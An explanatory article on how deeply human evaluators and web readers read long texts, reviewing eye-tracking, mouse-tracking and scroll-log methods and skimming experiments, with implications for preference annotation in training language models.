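# How much of a long text human evaluators read, and where they stop

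## What reading depth means and how it is measured

Reading depth is how much of a text a person reads, and how closely. It matters for artificial intelligence because the developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on people to read and judge what the models write. The developers treat each judgment as a verdict on the whole text, but the evaluator may not have read all of it. Most datasets don't record whether the evaluator did. As de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, most datasets keep the final label and leave out the process that led to it.

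Evaluators commonly judge responses in one of two ways. In preference annotation, a person reads a prompt and two responses, then marks the better response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". In a rating task, the person scores a single response on a scale, for example for helpfulness or accuracy. One public collection, OpenAssistant Conversations, holds 461,292 quality ratings (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025, *OASST-ETC Dataset*).

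Preference labels shape models through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first collect the comparisons. They then train a reward model, a second model that gives every response a number r for how much people would like it, and finally they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher numbers. The reward model usually learns from this formula, in which x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one:

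$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,\,y_w)} + e^{r(x,\,y_l)}}$$

If the chosen response scores one point above the other, the formula gives it a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted winners match the evaluators' choices as well as possible. A newer method, direct preference optimization, learns from the same pairs without a reward model. Developers also use such comparisons to test finished models, by counting how often one model's responses beat another's. The formula doesn't account for how much the evaluator read, so a choice made after reading both responses in full counts the same as one made after reading only the first sentence of each.

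### The measures

When people read, their eyes pause for about 200 to 250 milliseconds on average, then jump some seven to nine letters ahead. The pauses are called fixations and the jumps saccades. Readers take in words only during fixations and are effectively blind during saccades, which last 20 to 80 milliseconds. These figures come from the background section of *EMTeC* (Bolliger, Haller and colleagues, 2024), an eye-movement study of people reading machine-written texts. Word skipping means passing over a word without fixating it.

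Coverage is the share of a text's words on which the reader's gaze or cursor rested longer than a set minimum time, which varies between studies. De Langis and colleagues count a word once the cursor has stayed on it for 160 milliseconds. Eye-tracking researchers often report the omission rate instead, which is the percentage of words that received no fixation. A coverage of 55% from one instrument is therefore not quite equivalent to an omission rate of 45% from another.

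Dwell time is how long a reader's gaze or cursor stays on a text or part of it, or how long the page stays open. It is the easiest measure to collect but the hardest to interpret, because people linger on a word when it interests them, when it is difficult, or when their attention has wandered.

The stopping point is the furthest position a reader reached before leaving the text for good. It is easy to confuse with coverage, so an example may help. Here is a response of 20 words:

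> Store the vaccine in a refrigerator between two and eight degrees. Never freeze it. Discard any vial that has frozen.

Anna reads the first sentence closely, fixating ten words (all but "a"), and then stops. Ben reads faster and fixates ten words across the whole text: "Store", "vaccine", "refrigerator", "two", "eight", "degrees", "Never", "freeze", "Discard" and "frozen". Both have a coverage of 50%, but Anna's stopping point is word 11 and Ben's is word 20. If the last sentence had told people to thaw and reuse a frozen vial, only Ben would have had a chance to notice. Readers can also share a stopping point but differ in coverage. Someone who fixates only "Store" and "frozen" has the same stopping point as Ben but a coverage of 10%.

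The furthest fixation in a text can overstate how far someone read, or even suggest that they finished. Bolliger and colleagues noticed that many of their participants jumped to the middle or end of a text as soon as it appeared, to orient themselves, and only then began reading from the top. The researchers removed these initial fixations by hand.

### Why full coverage is not the benchmark

Even careful readers do not fixate every word. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, repeats a rough calculation by the psychologist Mark Seidenberg. A reader makes about four fixations a second, or 240 a minute, and sees seven or eight letters clearly in each, which works out to about 280 words a minute. With 240 fixations for 280 words, at least 40 words, or one in seven, are not fixated. The true share is higher, because readers fixate some words twice and go back to others.

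Those seven or eight letters also explain how a reader can skip a word and still see it. A short word such as "of" often falls inside the clear area around its neighbour. Readers also need little evidence to identify words that are common or predictable from context, and models of eye movement include this effect. In the E-Z Reader model, which Bolliger and colleagues describe, a word's frequency and predictability affect whether the eye rests on it and for how long.

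Reading depth also depends on the task. For *ZuCo 2.0* (2019), a set of eye and brain recordings, participants read some sentences normally and read others only to spot whether they contained a particular relation. When looking for a relation, they made fewer fixations, read faster and skipped more words. Looking for a relation is a simple form of annotation, so annotation itself probably leads to some extra skipping.

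It is harder to say how much skipping to expect from people judging chatbot responses. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded 24 people who read and compared responses averaging 58 words, and found an omission rate of about 51%. That figure includes ordinary word skipping, any skimming, and words whose fixations the tracker missed or the researchers filtered out, so it shouldn't be taken as the normal rate for careful reading. Nor should 50% coverage be taken to mean that someone read half the text. The pattern of the gaps is more informative than their total, because gaps scattered over small words suggest that the person was reading, while an unbroken run of unfixated words at the end suggests that they had stopped.

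A reader can fixate on a sentence without understanding it. Bolliger and colleagues therefore put a multiple-choice question after every text to keep people from skimming and clicking through. They did not claim that the questions measured comprehension. In an annotation study without such questions, coverage shows what an evaluator had the opportunity to judge, but little about how they understood it.

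### The laboratory eye tracker

The most precise instrument is an infrared camera that follows the pupil. Bolliger and colleagues seated participants in a windowless, soundproofed room, 60 centimetres from a screen, with head and chin on a rest. The camera recorded the position of one eye 2,000 times a second. Before the start, each participant looked at a grid of nine points, and the experimenter accepted the calibration only if the error at every point stayed below half a degree, or about half a centimetre on the screen.

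That accuracy is enough to tell which word a person is looking at, but not which letter, so researchers assign fixations to whole words. Over time, small head movements, watering eyes or changes in the pupil make the recorded position drift up or down, which can place a fixation on the line above or below the one the person is reading. Bolliger and colleagues corrected this drift by hand. They also excluded 12 of their 119 participants because of poor data or bad calibration.

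Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used a cheaper tracker that takes only 60 samples a second. They calibrated it on five points and used a program to match each fixation to the nearest word. When a fixation seemed to land on a different line but further to the right than the one before, the program treated the change of line as drift and moved the fixation back to the earlier line. That is a sensible guess for most left-to-right reading, but it could be wrong when someone jumps down a page to find the conclusion, and researchers studying skimming would want to keep those jumps.

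The bigger limitation is the length of the texts. Bolliger and colleagues kept each text short enough to fit on one screen in large type, and the longest was 130 words. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also chose prompts and responses to suit their display. Eye trackers can record longer reading, but these two studies could not detect readers who give up partway through a long text.

### Webcam gaze estimation

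Software can also estimate gaze from an ordinary webcam, which lets people take part from home. This works on the same principle but is much less precise. De Langis and colleagues considered webcams but decided against them because their frame rate and calibration are usually too poor to capture the small eye movements of reading.

A webcam that records 30 pictures a second takes one every 33 milliseconds, so a short saccade can begin and end between two pictures. If the error were three degrees instead of half a degree, the estimated gaze position would be off by about three centimetres, or several lines of normal text, at a viewing distance of 60 centimetres. Webcam data may still show which of two side-by-side responses someone is looking at, and for how long, but it is weak evidence of which words the person skipped or at which line they stopped.

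### Mouse-reveal tracking

A cheaper way to get word-level data is to have people read with the mouse. The text is blurred except for a small area around the cursor, and the reader moves the cursor to bring words into focus. The computer logs the movement and converts it into a time for each word. Following the method's designers, de Langis and colleagues dropped stops shorter than 160 milliseconds, which they treated as the cursor passing over a word, and stops longer than 4 seconds, which they treated as likely distractions.

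Wilcox, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*, validated the method on the Provo Corpus, a set of short English texts for which eye-tracking data already existed. Their word-by-word times correlated well with the eye-tracking times. Times they collected by self-paced reading, an older technique in which people press a key to see each next word, correlated less well. Self-paced reading is also less suited to measuring reading depth because people must call up every word, while the blurred text lets them skip words and go back. Participants sometimes stopped on single words, much as the eye does, and sometimes swept the cursor along steadily, slowing down where the text got harder.

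For *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025), researchers recruited 54 English and 57 Chinese speakers online and paid each £3.75 for a session with a median reading time of 25 minutes. De Langis and colleagues used the same approach to build PreferRead, their dataset of how people read during preference annotation.

The method slows people down, which was the main complaint in de Langis and colleagues' pilot study. It also keeps readers from glancing over the page to see how long a response is and whether it has a list at the end. More important, the validation concerns the time people spend on each word of a short passage. Wilcox and colleagues did not test whether people who have to push a cursor through a long response give up at the same point as people who can simply look. The extra effort might well make people stop earlier. Or the blur might make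 them more careful, since some pilot participants felt that the small window helped them concentrate.

### Scroll, viewport and cursor logs

Web pages can record how far a visitor scrolls and which part of the page is on the screen (the viewport) at each moment. These logs need no special equipment, do not disturb the reader, and work for texts of any length. They are better evidence that a passage was not read than that it was. If the last third of a response never appeared on the screen, the evaluator did not read it on that page, but if it did appear, they may have read it or just scrolled past it to reach the button below. The logs can locate a stopping point only to within a screenful, so they record none when both responses fit on the screen without scrolling.

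Ordinary cursor movements mostly do not fill the gap. Kirsh and Joy (2020) studied web users who run the cursor along the sentences as they read, like a finger on a page. Their cursor traces show speed, skipping and rereading, but the habit is uncommon. Everyone else leaves the cursor idle while reading.

### Task timing and the time budget

The crudest measure is the time between opening a task and submitting an answer, which almost any annotation platform can record. It doesn't show where the evaluator looked, and a long time is weak evidence of reading because the person may have been interrupted. But if the time is too short to read the whole text at typical reading speeds, that can be strong evidence that the evaluator skimmed or skipped some of it.

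Brysbaert's meta-analysis is the best source on reading speed. From 190 studies with 18,573 participants, he estimates an average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, with a 95% confidence interval of 230 to 246. Most adults fall between 175 and 300, so the 300 words a minute that textbooks long gave as normal is at the top of that range. The average may be too high for a mixed pool of online workers, because the participants were mostly university students and people read more slowly in a second language. In one study, students averaged 248 words a minute and people from the wider community averaged 218.

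An evaluator comparing two 600-word responses to a 100-word prompt has 1,300 words to read. Reading them once takes about 5 minutes 28 seconds at 238 words a minute, 4 minutes 20 seconds at 300, and almost seven and a half minutes at 175. These times don't include rereading, checking facts or deciding.

If the judgment arrives after 2 minutes, an evaluator who covered everything must have gone at 650 words a minute. The reading researcher Ronald Carver, whose work Brysbaert reviews, put skimming for ideas at 450 words a minute and scanning for particular words at 650. Brysbaert doubts that there are as many distinct kinds of reading as Carver proposed, but he keeps the distinction between reading and scanning, and covering everything in 2 minutes would be scanning. An evaluator reading at the average speed would get through 476 words in that time: the prompt, a little under two thirds of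 the first response, and none of the second. The time alone does not show whether the evaluator read that way or sampled a few lines from each response.

The 600-word responses are an assumption, and the texts in the recent reading studies are much shorter. In PreferRead, the prompt averages 84 words, the chosen response 142 and the rejected one 130, for a total of 356 words, or about a minute and a half at Brysbaert's speed. These averages are on the low side for present-day chatbots, because De Langis and colleagues drew their items from a 2022 dataset and left out the longest tenth to avoid burdening the annotators. The longest response they kept has 338 words.

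## Experiments on skimming under time pressure

People without enough time to read a whole text tend to skim it, reading fast and selectively and skipping words, paragraphs or whole pages. Skimmers who can find the important passages lose only details, but those who can't are as likely to miss the main point as anything else. Psychologists have studied this by giving people too little time to read a text and then testing their memory of it.

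Masson (1982) reported four skimming experiments in *Cognitive Processes in Skimming Stories*. According to Duggan and Payne (2009) in *Text Skimming*, Masson's participants read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds, which he set by instruction in one experiment and by a time limit in the other three. The participants then judged whether statements agreed with the text. Some statements concerned points that a separate group of readers had rated as important, some concerned unimportant points, and some required an inference. Masson made the false statements by changing the meaning of true ones.

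A simple count of correct "true" answers would reward a person who answers "true" to everything. Masson therefore used a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which compares the hit rate H (the share of true statements a person accepts) with the false-alarm rate F (the share of false statements the person accepts):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A person who accepts true and false statements equally often scores 0, and one who accepts 84% of the true statements and 16% of the false ones scores about 2.

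As reading sped up, d′ fell by roughly the same amount for all three kinds of statement. Faster readers also took longer to verify unimportant statements, but not important ones. Masson suggested that skimmers could not direct their eyes to the important passages, but gave important information more thought once they found it. In later experiments with passages of 100 to 500 words, performance on main points and details also fell about equally.

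Duggan and Payne doubted this evidence for two reasons. The texts were short, which gave readers little chance to work out what they could safely skip. The scores for important and unimportant statements also started from different levels, so equal drops need not mean that people forgot equal amounts. In one of Masson's experiments, d′ after normal reading was about 2.2 for important statements and 1.8 for unimportant ones.

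### Skimming the whole or reading half

Duggan and Payne tested whether a person with too little time does better to skim a whole text or to read half of it properly. In their first experiment, 32 students at the University of Manchester read two articles adapted from *Scientific American*, one on hypnosis (3,134 words) and one on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (3,252 words). Each article took up 11 screen pages, each with its own heading. The time limits were 313 and 325 seconds, so finishing required reading 600 words a minute. At the average speed of 238, a student would have got through about 40% of the article.

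Each student skimmed one article and read half of the other. When skimming, they could open any page and divide their time as they liked. When reading half, they could open only the first or the second half, and the researchers told them to read straight through at their normal speed. In both conditions, the students then judged 54 statements, half of them false, about the whole article, including the pages that the half-text readers had not seen.

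Students did better on important statements after skimming (average d′ 1.67) than after reading half the text (1.13), a statistically significant difference. The gains on unimportant statements (0.92 against 0.86) and on inferences (1.38 against 1.21) were not significant, although an experiment with 32 people could easily miss a small gain. Students also tried to pick the page on which a sentence had appeared. Skimmers were no better than half-text readers, and both groups were right about a quarter of the time.

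Skimmers also answered "true" more often than half-text readers. On important statements, this mostly helped them, since they accepted more of the true ones (83% against 67%) and almost the same share of the false ones (28% against 29%). On unimportant statements, they accepted more of the true ones (70% against 61%) but also more of the false ones (40% against 32%), so they were hardly better at telling true from false.

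Duggan and Payne suggest that skimmers may not realise how incomplete their understanding is. A simpler explanation is that the half-text readers knew they had not seen half the article and were more cautious about unfamiliar statements. The pattern was also inconsistent. It was not significant in the second or fourth experiment, and in the third it appeared only among students who skimmed their second article.

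Skimmers opened 9.2 of the 11 pages on average, and apart from revisits, all but one went through the pages in order. They spent much less time on the last three pages than on the first three. But the half-text readers, who were supposed to read steadily, also spent less time on their last page than on their first. A countdown alone can cause this decline, because slower readers run out of time before the end, so the page times alone don't show whether a skimmer lost interest in the later pages or never got to them.

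### Half of every paragraph

For the second experiment, Duggan and Payne recruited another 32 students. For the half-text readers, a program now covered either the first or the second half of every paragraph with rows of the letter X, leaving about 53 words visible in each. The researchers expected the first halves to be more useful, because writers often open a paragraph with its main point.

This time skimmers had no significant advantage. Their d′ for important statements was 1.42, compared with 1.27 for students who saw the first halves and 1.21 for those who saw the second halves. The first halves were also not significantly more useful than the second. The materials may partly explain that result, because the researchers had arranged the paragraph divisions so that each half supplied the same number of important test statements. If more of the important points had come at the start,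 students who saw the first halves would presumably have done better.

Skimmers beat people who had read half the article in one block, but not people who had read a piece of every paragraph. Duggan and Payne therefore conclude that the advantage in the first experiment may have come mainly from spreading attention over the whole article, and less from recognising important sentences.

They also tracked the skimmers' eyes and obtained usable recordings from 28 of the 32. Their tracker was not accurate enough to show which word a skimmer was looking at on a full page of small type, so they added up the gaze time on each half-paragraph and divided it by the number of words. Skimmers spent significantly more time per word on the first half of a paragraph than on the second. They also spent more time per word on paragraphs near the top of the page than on those further down.

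Many skimmers seem to have glanced over the whole page before they started reading, much as Bolliger and colleagues' participants did. On their first visit to each half of a paragraph, the skimmers spent 3.67 milliseconds per word on the first half and 1.30 on the second. For halves of about 53 words, those visits lasted roughly 195 and 70 milliseconds, less than an average fixation, so the first visit often involved one fixation or none.

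### Skimming a website

In the last two experiments, each with 32 new students, Duggan and Payne arranged the same articles like small websites. The home page led to four topics, and each topic led to further pages. In Experiment 3A, students could only move up and down this hierarchy, so they had to go back through the home page to change topic. In Experiment 3B, the researchers added links between the pages of a topic and from each topic to the next. Half-text readers could open only two of the four topics.

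Skimming again improved memory for important statements with the extra links, but not without them. The table gives the average d′ for each of the four experiments, with the skimmers' score first and the comparison readers' second. Only the gains on important statements in Experiments 1 and 3B were statistically significant.

| Experiment | What comparison readers saw | Important | Unimportant | Inference |
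|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One half of the article | 1.67 / 1.13 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 1.38 / 1.21 |
| 2 | First half of every paragraph | 1.42 / 1.27 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 1.36 / 1.32 |
| 2 | Second half of every paragraph | 1.42 / 1.21 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 1.36 / 1.31 |
| 3A | Two of four topics, few links | 1.19 / 1.22 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 1.06 / 1.19 |
| 3B | Two of four topics, more links | 1.44 / 1.05 | 0.65 / 0.89 | 1.09 / 0.96 |

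Duggan and Payne conclude that awkward navigation made skimming less effective. The evidence is only suggestive, because different students took part in the two experiments. The skimmers remembered less in 3A than in 3B, but the half-text readers remembered more, and the two differences together removed the advantage of skimming.

*Skim reading by satisficing* (Duggan and Payne, 2011) reanalyzes the eye-movement recordings from the researchers' 2009 study. It reports that skimmers directed their attention to the most important information and that this improved their memory of the text. This is a stronger claim than in 2009, when Duggan and Payne attributed the benefit mainly to spreading attention widely. The two explanations are compatible, since a reader can sample every paragraph and still spend longer on the more important sentences. But the new analysis used the same students and the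 same two articles, so it is not a replication.

### The satisficing account

If skimmers do find important information, they must somehow decide what to skip before they have read it. Reader and Payne (2007), in *Allocating time across multiple texts*, proposed that they use a simple rule called satisficing. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for accepting the first option that is good enough, such as an offer on a house, without looking for the best one. The reading version also borrows from biologists' models of foraging, in which an animal leaves a patch of food when it no longer finds enough there. For a reader, the patch may be a paragraph:

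1. Start reading at the beginning of the paragraph.
2. While reading, keep track of how quickly it yields useful information.
3. Compare that rate with a minimum acceptable rate, the threshold.
4. Read on while the rate stays above the threshold. When it drops below, leave the paragraph and start the next one.

Under time pressure, a reader would set a high threshold for continuing and leave most paragraphs early. The reader never has to compare paragraphs or decide in advance which is best.

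Suppose a text has three paragraphs of four sentences each, and every sentence takes five seconds to read. The numbers below measure the useful information in each sentence, in arbitrary points. The reader moves on after any sentence below a threshold of 4 points.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph A | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 (unread) |
| Paragraph B | 7 | 3 | 2 (unread) | 1 (unread) |
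| Paragraph C | 6 | 2 | 1 (unread) | 1 (unread) |

The satisficing reader leaves paragraph A after the third sentence, and B and C after the second. This reader reads seven sentences in 35 seconds and collects 36 of the 42 available points. Someone who read straight through for 35 seconds would finish A, stop after the third sentence of B and collect 31 points. Satisficing works well here because each paragraph's sentences are ordered from most to least valuable.

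Suppose the last sentence of paragraph B is worth 10 points instead of 1 because it contains a warning that overturns the advice before it. The satisficing reader reads the same sentences as before, since nothing in the first two sentences of B hints at the warning. The reader still collects 36 points, now out of 51, and misses the most important sentence in the text. The reader would have to lower the threshold to 2 to reach it, and would then read 11 of the 12 sentences.

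The same reader stopped at the second sentence of C, the tenth of 12 overall. A scroll log would show that the reader got most of the way through the text, even though they skipped the warning two sentences earlier.

### How well the evidence supports it

Reader and Payne developed the account from an experiment in which people had 7 or 15 minutes to learn about the human heart from four texts of different difficulty. Most people opened a text, read it for as long as it seemed good enough, and moved on, rather than sampling the texts first to find the one that suited them best. Even so, the more knowledgeable participants spent more time on the harder texts. In a second experiment, which added an outline of each text, sampling became the most common strategy, but people learned no more than before.

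Payne, Duggan and Neth (2007), in *Discretionary task interleaving*, studied when people who divide their time between tasks decide to leave one for another. In one kind of task, participants made words from sets of letters and could switch to another set at any time. They tended to stay longer where they were having more success, as one would expect from a threshold rule. They also tended to switch just after completing a subgoal. Success is easier to measure in such a task than in reading, because researchers can count the words a person finds.

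The evidence is less direct for reading itself. The skimmers in Duggan and Payne's experiments went through the pages in order and favoured the beginnings of paragraphs, as satisficing readers would. But a reader who habitually read the first sentence or two of every paragraph, whatever it contained, would produce a similar pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary how informative the openings are and see whether people stay longer in paragraphs with more informative ones.

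Satisficing within paragraphs also doesn't explain why skimmers spent more time on the first paragraph of a page than on the third. Duggan and Payne suggest that later paragraphs may repeat what the reader already knows, that writers put the important material first, or that readers also judge the page and the whole document, and raise their threshold when these disappoint. Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012), in *Adaptive browsing*, concede that the account doesn't specify how readers set the threshold or how large a unit of text they judge. It can therefore fit many reading patterns after the fact.

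### How instructions change reading

Skimmers do not always favour the beginning of a text. Strukelj and Niehorster (2018), in *One page of text*, tracked the eyes of 60 native Swedish speakers, recruited mostly around a university campus, as they read eight texts of 146 words each. Each person read two texts normally, two very thoroughly, two quickly while still trying to understand them, and two to look for spelling errors, though the texts contained none. There was no time limit. After each text, participants answered five multiple-choice questions about its content.

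The table compares the four ways of reading. The researchers analysed reading times as logarithms, and the percentages are correct only if these were natural logarithms. The last column gives the share of eye jumps that went up or down the page, not counting the normal return to the start of the next line.

| Instruction | Time on screen, compared with normal | Correct answers out of five, compared with normal | Vertical eye jumps |
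|---|---|---|---|
| Read normally | – | – | 14.9% |
| Read thoroughly | 32% longer | 0.35 more | 15.5% |
| Skim | 43% shorter | 0.69 fewer | 12.8% |
| Check spelling | 29% longer | 0.72 fewer | 16.9% |

Skimmers skipped more words, made longer jumps and went back to earlier parts of the text less often than thorough readers. Readers checking for spelling errors skipped fewer words than normal readers and looked at them for longer, but understood about as little as the skimmers. Readers can therefore look at most of a text, and for a long time, but understand little of it if they are attending to something else.

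Strukelj and Niehorster found that people returned to words early in the text more often than to later ones when they read normally, but spread their attention fairly evenly down the page when they skimmed. This analysis excluded the first and last lines, where reading times were very different. In Manchester, skimmers had concentrated on the beginnings of paragraphs and pages. The difference in time pressure may explain this. The Swedish skimmers chose their own pace and went about 1.75 times as fast as they normally read, whereas the Manchester students would have needed roughly two and a half times the average speed to finish. The Swedish texts were also barely longer than one Manchester paragraph, so skimmers had no next paragraph to save time for.

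### From students to raters

Instructions probably also affect how people read the chatbot responses they judge. An evaluator told to look for factual errors is likely to read differently from one asked which response is more pleasant to read, and one checking the formatting may look at every line but take in little of the argument. The stakes of the task matter too. In a second experiment by Wilkinson and colleagues, readers preparing for a harder test spent more of their time on the harder texts.

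The memory results are harder to apply to evaluators. The Manchester students answered questions after the text had disappeared, whereas an evaluator usually has both responses on the screen and can look back, so forgetting a detail doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong judgment. But an evaluator who skipped a false sentence may not know there is anything to look back for.

Magazine articles also suit skimmers better than many responses would, because editors help writers put the important points where readers expect them. Someone who reads the openings can get the gist of an article, but a mistake can be anywhere in a response. If two responses open with the same correct answer and one goes wrong near the end, an evaluator who satisfices may judge them equally good. Preference annotation also requires comparing two texts, which satisficing readers don't do as they go. Evaluators might instead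 sample both responses first, as most of Reader and Payne's participants did once they had outlines. None of these experiments tested people whose task was to judge quality.

A time limit determined when the Manchester students stopped. Even without one, evaluators might not read everything, since a study by Wilkinson and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people use all the time they have. It required 32 students to study texts about the heart for 30 minutes and allowed them up to 15 more before a test. The students stopped after 31.2 minutes on average, although half of them had eight texts totaling more than 11,000 words, which would take about 45 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

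## Where web readers and search judges stop reading

Unlike students studying for a test, web readers can leave a page whenever they like, and most leave within seconds. In *Not Quite the Average* (2008), Weinreich, Obendorf and colleagues recorded the everyday web use of 25 volunteers for an average of 105 days each in 2004 and 2005. Their software timed 137,272 page visits, from when the page began to appear until the person moved on or closed it.

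The table shows how many visits were still going on after a given time. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that people left at a steady rate between rows.

| Time since the page appeared | Visits still open, out of 100 | Open visits that ended each second, since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 75 | 7% |
| 10 seconds | 48 | 7% |
| 2 minutes | about 10 | 1.4% |

If people had kept leaving at 7% a second, fewer than one visit in 5,000 would have lasted two minutes. Liu, White and Dumais (2010), in *Understanding web browsing behaviors through Weibull analysis of dwell time*, compare leaving a page to the breakdown of a machine. They describe both with the Weibull distribution, a curve that engineers use to predict failures, and report that it improves the fit to real browsing data. The share S of visits still open after t seconds is

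$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

where λ sets the time scale and k the shape. If k is 1, people leave at a constant rate. If k is above 1, they leave faster the longer they have stayed, as old machines fail more often than new ones. If k is below 1, they leave more slowly, which is roughly what happened after the first ten seconds in Weinreich and colleagues' data.

The rate can fall even if no one becomes more committed as they read, because visitors who only want a link leave early and people who came to read make up more of the visits that remain. Of the first-time visits that lasted more than two minutes, a fifth lasted more than half an hour and up to five days. The researchers think most of those were windows left open in the background rather than people reading.

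People also made short visits to longer pages. About half of all first-time visits lasted less than 12 seconds, and the pages in those visits averaged 430 words. At Brysbaert's average speed of 238 words a minute, a person can read about 48 words in 12 seconds.

### The estimate that people read 20% of a page

In *How Little Do Users Read?* (2008), the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen used these logs to estimate that people have time to read at most 28% of the words on an average page, and more likely 20%. He had no gaze data, so he calculated these widely repeated figures from the time people spent on each page and an assumed reading speed.

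Nielsen started with 59,573 page views from the study. He removed visits shorter than 4 seconds or longer than 10 minutes and visits to pages with fewer than 20 words, which left 45,237. For pages of 30 to 1,250 words, he found that the average visit lasted about 25 seconds plus 4.4 seconds for every 100 words. He assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute, rather than his usual 200, because the participants were highly literate.

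The average page view in the full dataset had 593 words. Nielsen's formula gives a visit to a page of that length as 25 + 4.4 × 5.93, or about 51 seconds. The table shows how many words a visitor could read in that time under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Words read | Share of the page |
|---|---|---|
| 300 words a minute for the whole visit | 255 | 43% |
| 250 words a minute for the whole visit | 213 | 36% |
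| 238 words a minute for the whole visit | 203 | 34% |
| 200 words a minute for the whole visit | 170 | 29% |
| 250 words a minute, but no reading in the first 25 seconds | 109 | 18% |

Nielsen's stated speed of 250 words a minute therefore gives a maximum of 36%, not the published 28%. His usual speed of 200 gives about 28%, so he may have used it by mistake. Neither speed explains his other well-known claim, that people read half the text only on pages of 111 words or fewer. The formula puts that limit at about 330 words for a speed of 250 and about 236 words for a speed of 200.

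The lower estimate of 20% depends on how much of the visit people spend on things other than reading. Nielsen suggests that they use part of the fixed 25 seconds to look at pictures and work out the layout. This is plausible, but the logs don't measure how long it takes. The formula also describes the average visit, which is longer than the typical one because a few visits are long. Nielsen left out visits shorter than 4 seconds, which made up 17% of page views, and in many of these people can have read almost nothing.

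Others have since repeated the estimate with too much confidence. A US government guide to plain language, *How do people use the web?*, says writers must keep a page to 110 words or fewer if they want people to read half of it. The University of Michigan Library's *People Don't Read on the Web* calls Nielsen's calculation an eye-tracking study.

### The F-shaped pattern

In 2006 the Nielsen Norman Group, the consultancy Nielsen co-founded, used eye tracking to study how people scan web text and described an F-shaped pattern. People read across the top of the content, move down and read across a shorter stretch, then look down the left side. The first lines, and the first words of each line, therefore get more attention than the rest.

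The consultancy later tried to correct the impression that people always read this way. It now says people read in an F pattern when the text has little or no formatting, they want to be quick, and they are not interested enough to read every word. It also describes a "commitment pattern", in which motivated people look at almost everything, but warns designers not to expect this often.

The pattern usually appears in a heat map, a picture of the page coloured to show where people looked most. A heat map that combines many readers can't show where any one of them stopped. Suppose ten people read a page of ten lines. If five read every line and five stop after the second, each of the last eight lines gets half as much attention as each of the first two. The map would look the same if all ten read the whole page but spent half as much time on each of the last eight lines. Only the separate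 recordings would show the difference.

### How far people scroll

Readers also look less at what they have to scroll to see. Designers call the bottom edge of the screen, before any scrolling, the fold. In an analysis of 57,453 fixations, the Nielsen Norman Group found that the 100 pixels just above the fold got 102% more viewing than the 100 pixels just below. The two strips are the same height and almost next to each other, so a gradual loss of interest can't easily explain the gap.

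Figures for the whole page are harder to interpret. *Scrolling and the illusion of completeness* (Oldfield, 2020) cites the consultancy's 2018 finding that people spent 57% of their viewing time above the fold. According to an article in the Web Performance Calendar, the analytics company Chartbeat, which measures how people use its customers' websites, found almost the opposite, with visitors spending 66% of their attention below the fold. Chartbeat's data included phones, where less of the page fits above the fold, and did not come from laboratory eye tracking. Both figures may be right for their own pages and devices, but neither gives a general stopping point.

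According to the University of Michigan Library, Chartbeat analysed the online magazine *Slate* and other sites in 2013 and found that most visitors scrolled through only about 50 to 60% of an article page. Scroll depth shows where visitors stop more accurately than Nielsen's estimate does, but it is a worse measure of reading because people can scroll past text without looking at it.

Participants in Weinreich and colleagues' study clicked the link to the next page of Google results more often than they clicked any one result in the lower half of the page. That link was at the bottom, so they must have scrolled past the lower results to reach it, though some may have read them and found nothing useful.

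### Search pages with an AI answer at the top

Search engines now often put a machine-written answer above the links. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) tested how people read such pages in a Melbourne laboratory. Their 36 participants were mostly young. Half had a master's degree and another 22% had a doctorate. Each completed ten search tasks, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity.

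For each task, participants saw a copy of a Google results page. At the top was an "AI Overview", Google's summary of several search results, followed by ten ordinary links. Participants could open the links and take as long as they liked, but could not type a new query. On average, 44% of the page was visible without scrolling. The researchers had removed the source links from the overviews because their eye-tracking equipment could not handle them.

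Participants looked at the overview for an average of 27.3 seconds and at the links for 14.8 seconds, although the links contained 2.8 times as many words. That is 170 milliseconds per word of the overview and 34 per word of the links. At a normal reading speed of 238 words a minute, a person takes about 252 milliseconds per word. The average participant had time to read about two thirds of the overview at that speed, or all of it by reading faster, but only about 13% of the text in the links.

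Over the ten tasks, participants spent about four times as long looking above the fold as below it. Fixations lasted about 232 milliseconds in both places, so the difference came from the number of fixations. Even so, 25 of the 36 participants looked at the tenth link at some point, compared with 30 for the fifth, 34 for the fourth and all 36 for the first. These counts cover all ten tasks, so they presumably include people who reached the tenth link only once.

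Viewing time per word fell from 99.5 milliseconds for the first link to 35.9 for the seventh, then rose to between 45 and 55 for the last three. The averages for the lower links cover fewer people, who may have been more thorough readers, so the rise may have little to do with how interesting those links were.

Allawati and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, whose participants saw pages with links only or with one short answer above the links. The table shows the share of viewing time for each part of the page. The last column adds up to 90%, so people probably spent the other 10% looking elsewhere on the page.

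| Part of the page | Links only | Short answer and links | AI overview and links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or overview | – | 50% | 59% |
| First link | 31% | 20% | 9% |
| Second link | 21% | 9% | 6% |
| Third link | 16% | 5% | 4% |
| Fourth to tenth links | 32% | 17% | 12% |

The top left of the page still attracted the most attention, as it did before AI overviews, but the overview now occupies that spot. The researchers suspect that people looked at the overview out of interest and not just because it came first. They point to an older study in which people paid more attention to the first link than to the advertisements above it. But they never put the overview lower on the page, so they can't separate the two explanations. The participants and page designs also differed between the studies in the table.

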